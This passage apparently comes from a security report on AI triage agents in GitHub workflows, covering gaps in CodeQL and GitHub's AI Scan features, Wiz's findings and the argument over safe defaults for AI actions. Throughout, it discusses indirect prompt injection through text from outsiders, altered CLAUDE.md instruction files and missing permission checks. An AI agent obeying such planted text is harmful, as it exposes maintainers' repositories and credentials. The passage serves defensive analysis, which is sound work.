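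During the preview, CodeQL reported more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 158,000 repositories, and maintainers fixed about 15% of them. Some of the rest were probably false alarms or too minor to fix, but the low rate still suggests that delivering a warning is easier than getting someone to act on it. GitHub responded by adding suggested fixes for one of the most frequent findings, workflows that don't state their permissions.

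The prompt injection check that GitHub added to CodeQL in July 2026 doesn't cover workflow files. An August update improved the checks for workflow files, but mainly for older kinds of fault. GitHub (2026) says that CodeQL now classifies scheduled workflows correctly when it decides whether an outsider can trigger them, presumably as ones that outsiders can't. Outsiders can't trigger a scheduled workflow, but a triage agent that runs on a schedule still reads what they have written.

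GitHub has since added scanning that uses a language model, under the name AI Scan. It consists of several features with similar names:

| Feature | What it examines | Workflow files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI applications scanning | Risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents | Not mentioned in GitHub's overview |
| AI Scan for pull requests | Changes in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover | Unpinned actions are among the listed findings |
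| AI Scan for repositories | All the code in a repository | Possibly, since it also covers CodeQL's languages |

AI applications scanning, which GitHub previewed in October 2026, could help these projects, but it may not cover their triage agents. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* mentions applications and agents but not the workflows that start them, and a triage agent often consists of only a workflow file.

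AI Scan for pull requests is hard to rely on for the same purpose. It runs only when a change includes a language that it supports and CodeQL does not, and CodeQL already covers workflow files. So although AI Scan can report unpinned actions, it may not run on a pull request that edits only a workflow. It also skips pull requests from forks and from Dependabot, so it would not examine a Dependabot update that moves a pinned action to a new version. It sensibly ignores instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which a contributor could have altered.

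Scanning changes also misses a copied file that nobody touches. GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that closes this gap by scanning the whole repository, including for faults that rule-based analysis can miss. Organisation owners and security managers turn it on after their enterprise has allowed it, a setup that doesn't fit a volunteer with a personal account. Such a volunteer can use AI Scan for pull requests on a public repository, but GitHub charges for it in AI credits once any included credits run out.

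Even companies that can pay for security scanners can't count on them to find every flaw. *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that GitHub's security scanning missed a critical weakness in a workflow belonging to the data company Snowflake, which Wiz's AI agent then found. The comparison comes from a researcher at Wiz, which sells a competing product, but the miss is still a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that a workflow is safe.

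### Who should make the safe choice

Vendors and researchers largely agree on which settings are dangerous but disagree about whether maintainers should have to know about them. Many vendors offer a flexible action, describe the risks in the documentation and leave the decision to the maintainer. Wiz wants the safe setting built in, so that people without write access cannot supply text to a model unless the maintainer deliberately allows it.

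The vendors' approach is defensible because an action's developers can't see the rest of the workflow, and a setting that is unsafe in a public repository may be harmless in a private one with three members. Wang and colleagues examine four properties of AI actions, including whether an action can run commands and whether it checks who started it, and write that none is a vulnerability in itself. The danger depends on how a project combines these properties with text from strangers. Wiz likewise calls the lack of a permission check "a design choice, not a bug".

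Wiz objects that this choice shifts responsibility to people who may not understand what it involves. Its list of actions without a check includes Anthropic's separate action for security reviews, so a maintainer can't assume that one vendor's products behave alike. The scan supports Wiz's objection, because most of the protected workflows were protected by a guard that came with the action. GitGuardian similarly complains that GitHub's older advice placed much of the burden on whoever wrote the workflow, and it welcomes the roadmap for moving that burden to the platform. Both companies sell security products, but built-in protection would, if anything, reduce the need for them.

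Documentation is a poor substitute for a safe default when people copy files, because they can copy a risky setting without opening the page that explains it. The vendors' case is weakest for their own templates. Unlike someone who searches for a permissive option and turns it on, someone who copies an official example with the option already on has accepted the vendor's decision, usually without knowing there was one.

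The same difference affects how many projects a fix reaches. After Wiz's report on trusted bots, OpenAI changed its action and Anthropic changed its documentation. OpenAI's change could reach every project that used the moving label, while Anthropic's helped only people who reread the page.

Safe defaults aren't enough for issue triage, which depends on text from strangers. Maintainers will turn the protection off, and a warning in the log won't necessarily stop them, as `ambient-code` showed. A clearer option name would help when they make that choice. GitHub put the word "unsafe" in its opt-out, whereas `allowed_non_write_users` reads like an ordinary user list.

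An action can also apply stricter rules when a maintainer chooses a risky option. Anthropic's action, for example, withholds credentials in that case. Microsoft found a gap in this protection, which has since been fixed. Projects that had copied the permissive example and followed the moving label received both the protection and the fix without editing their files.
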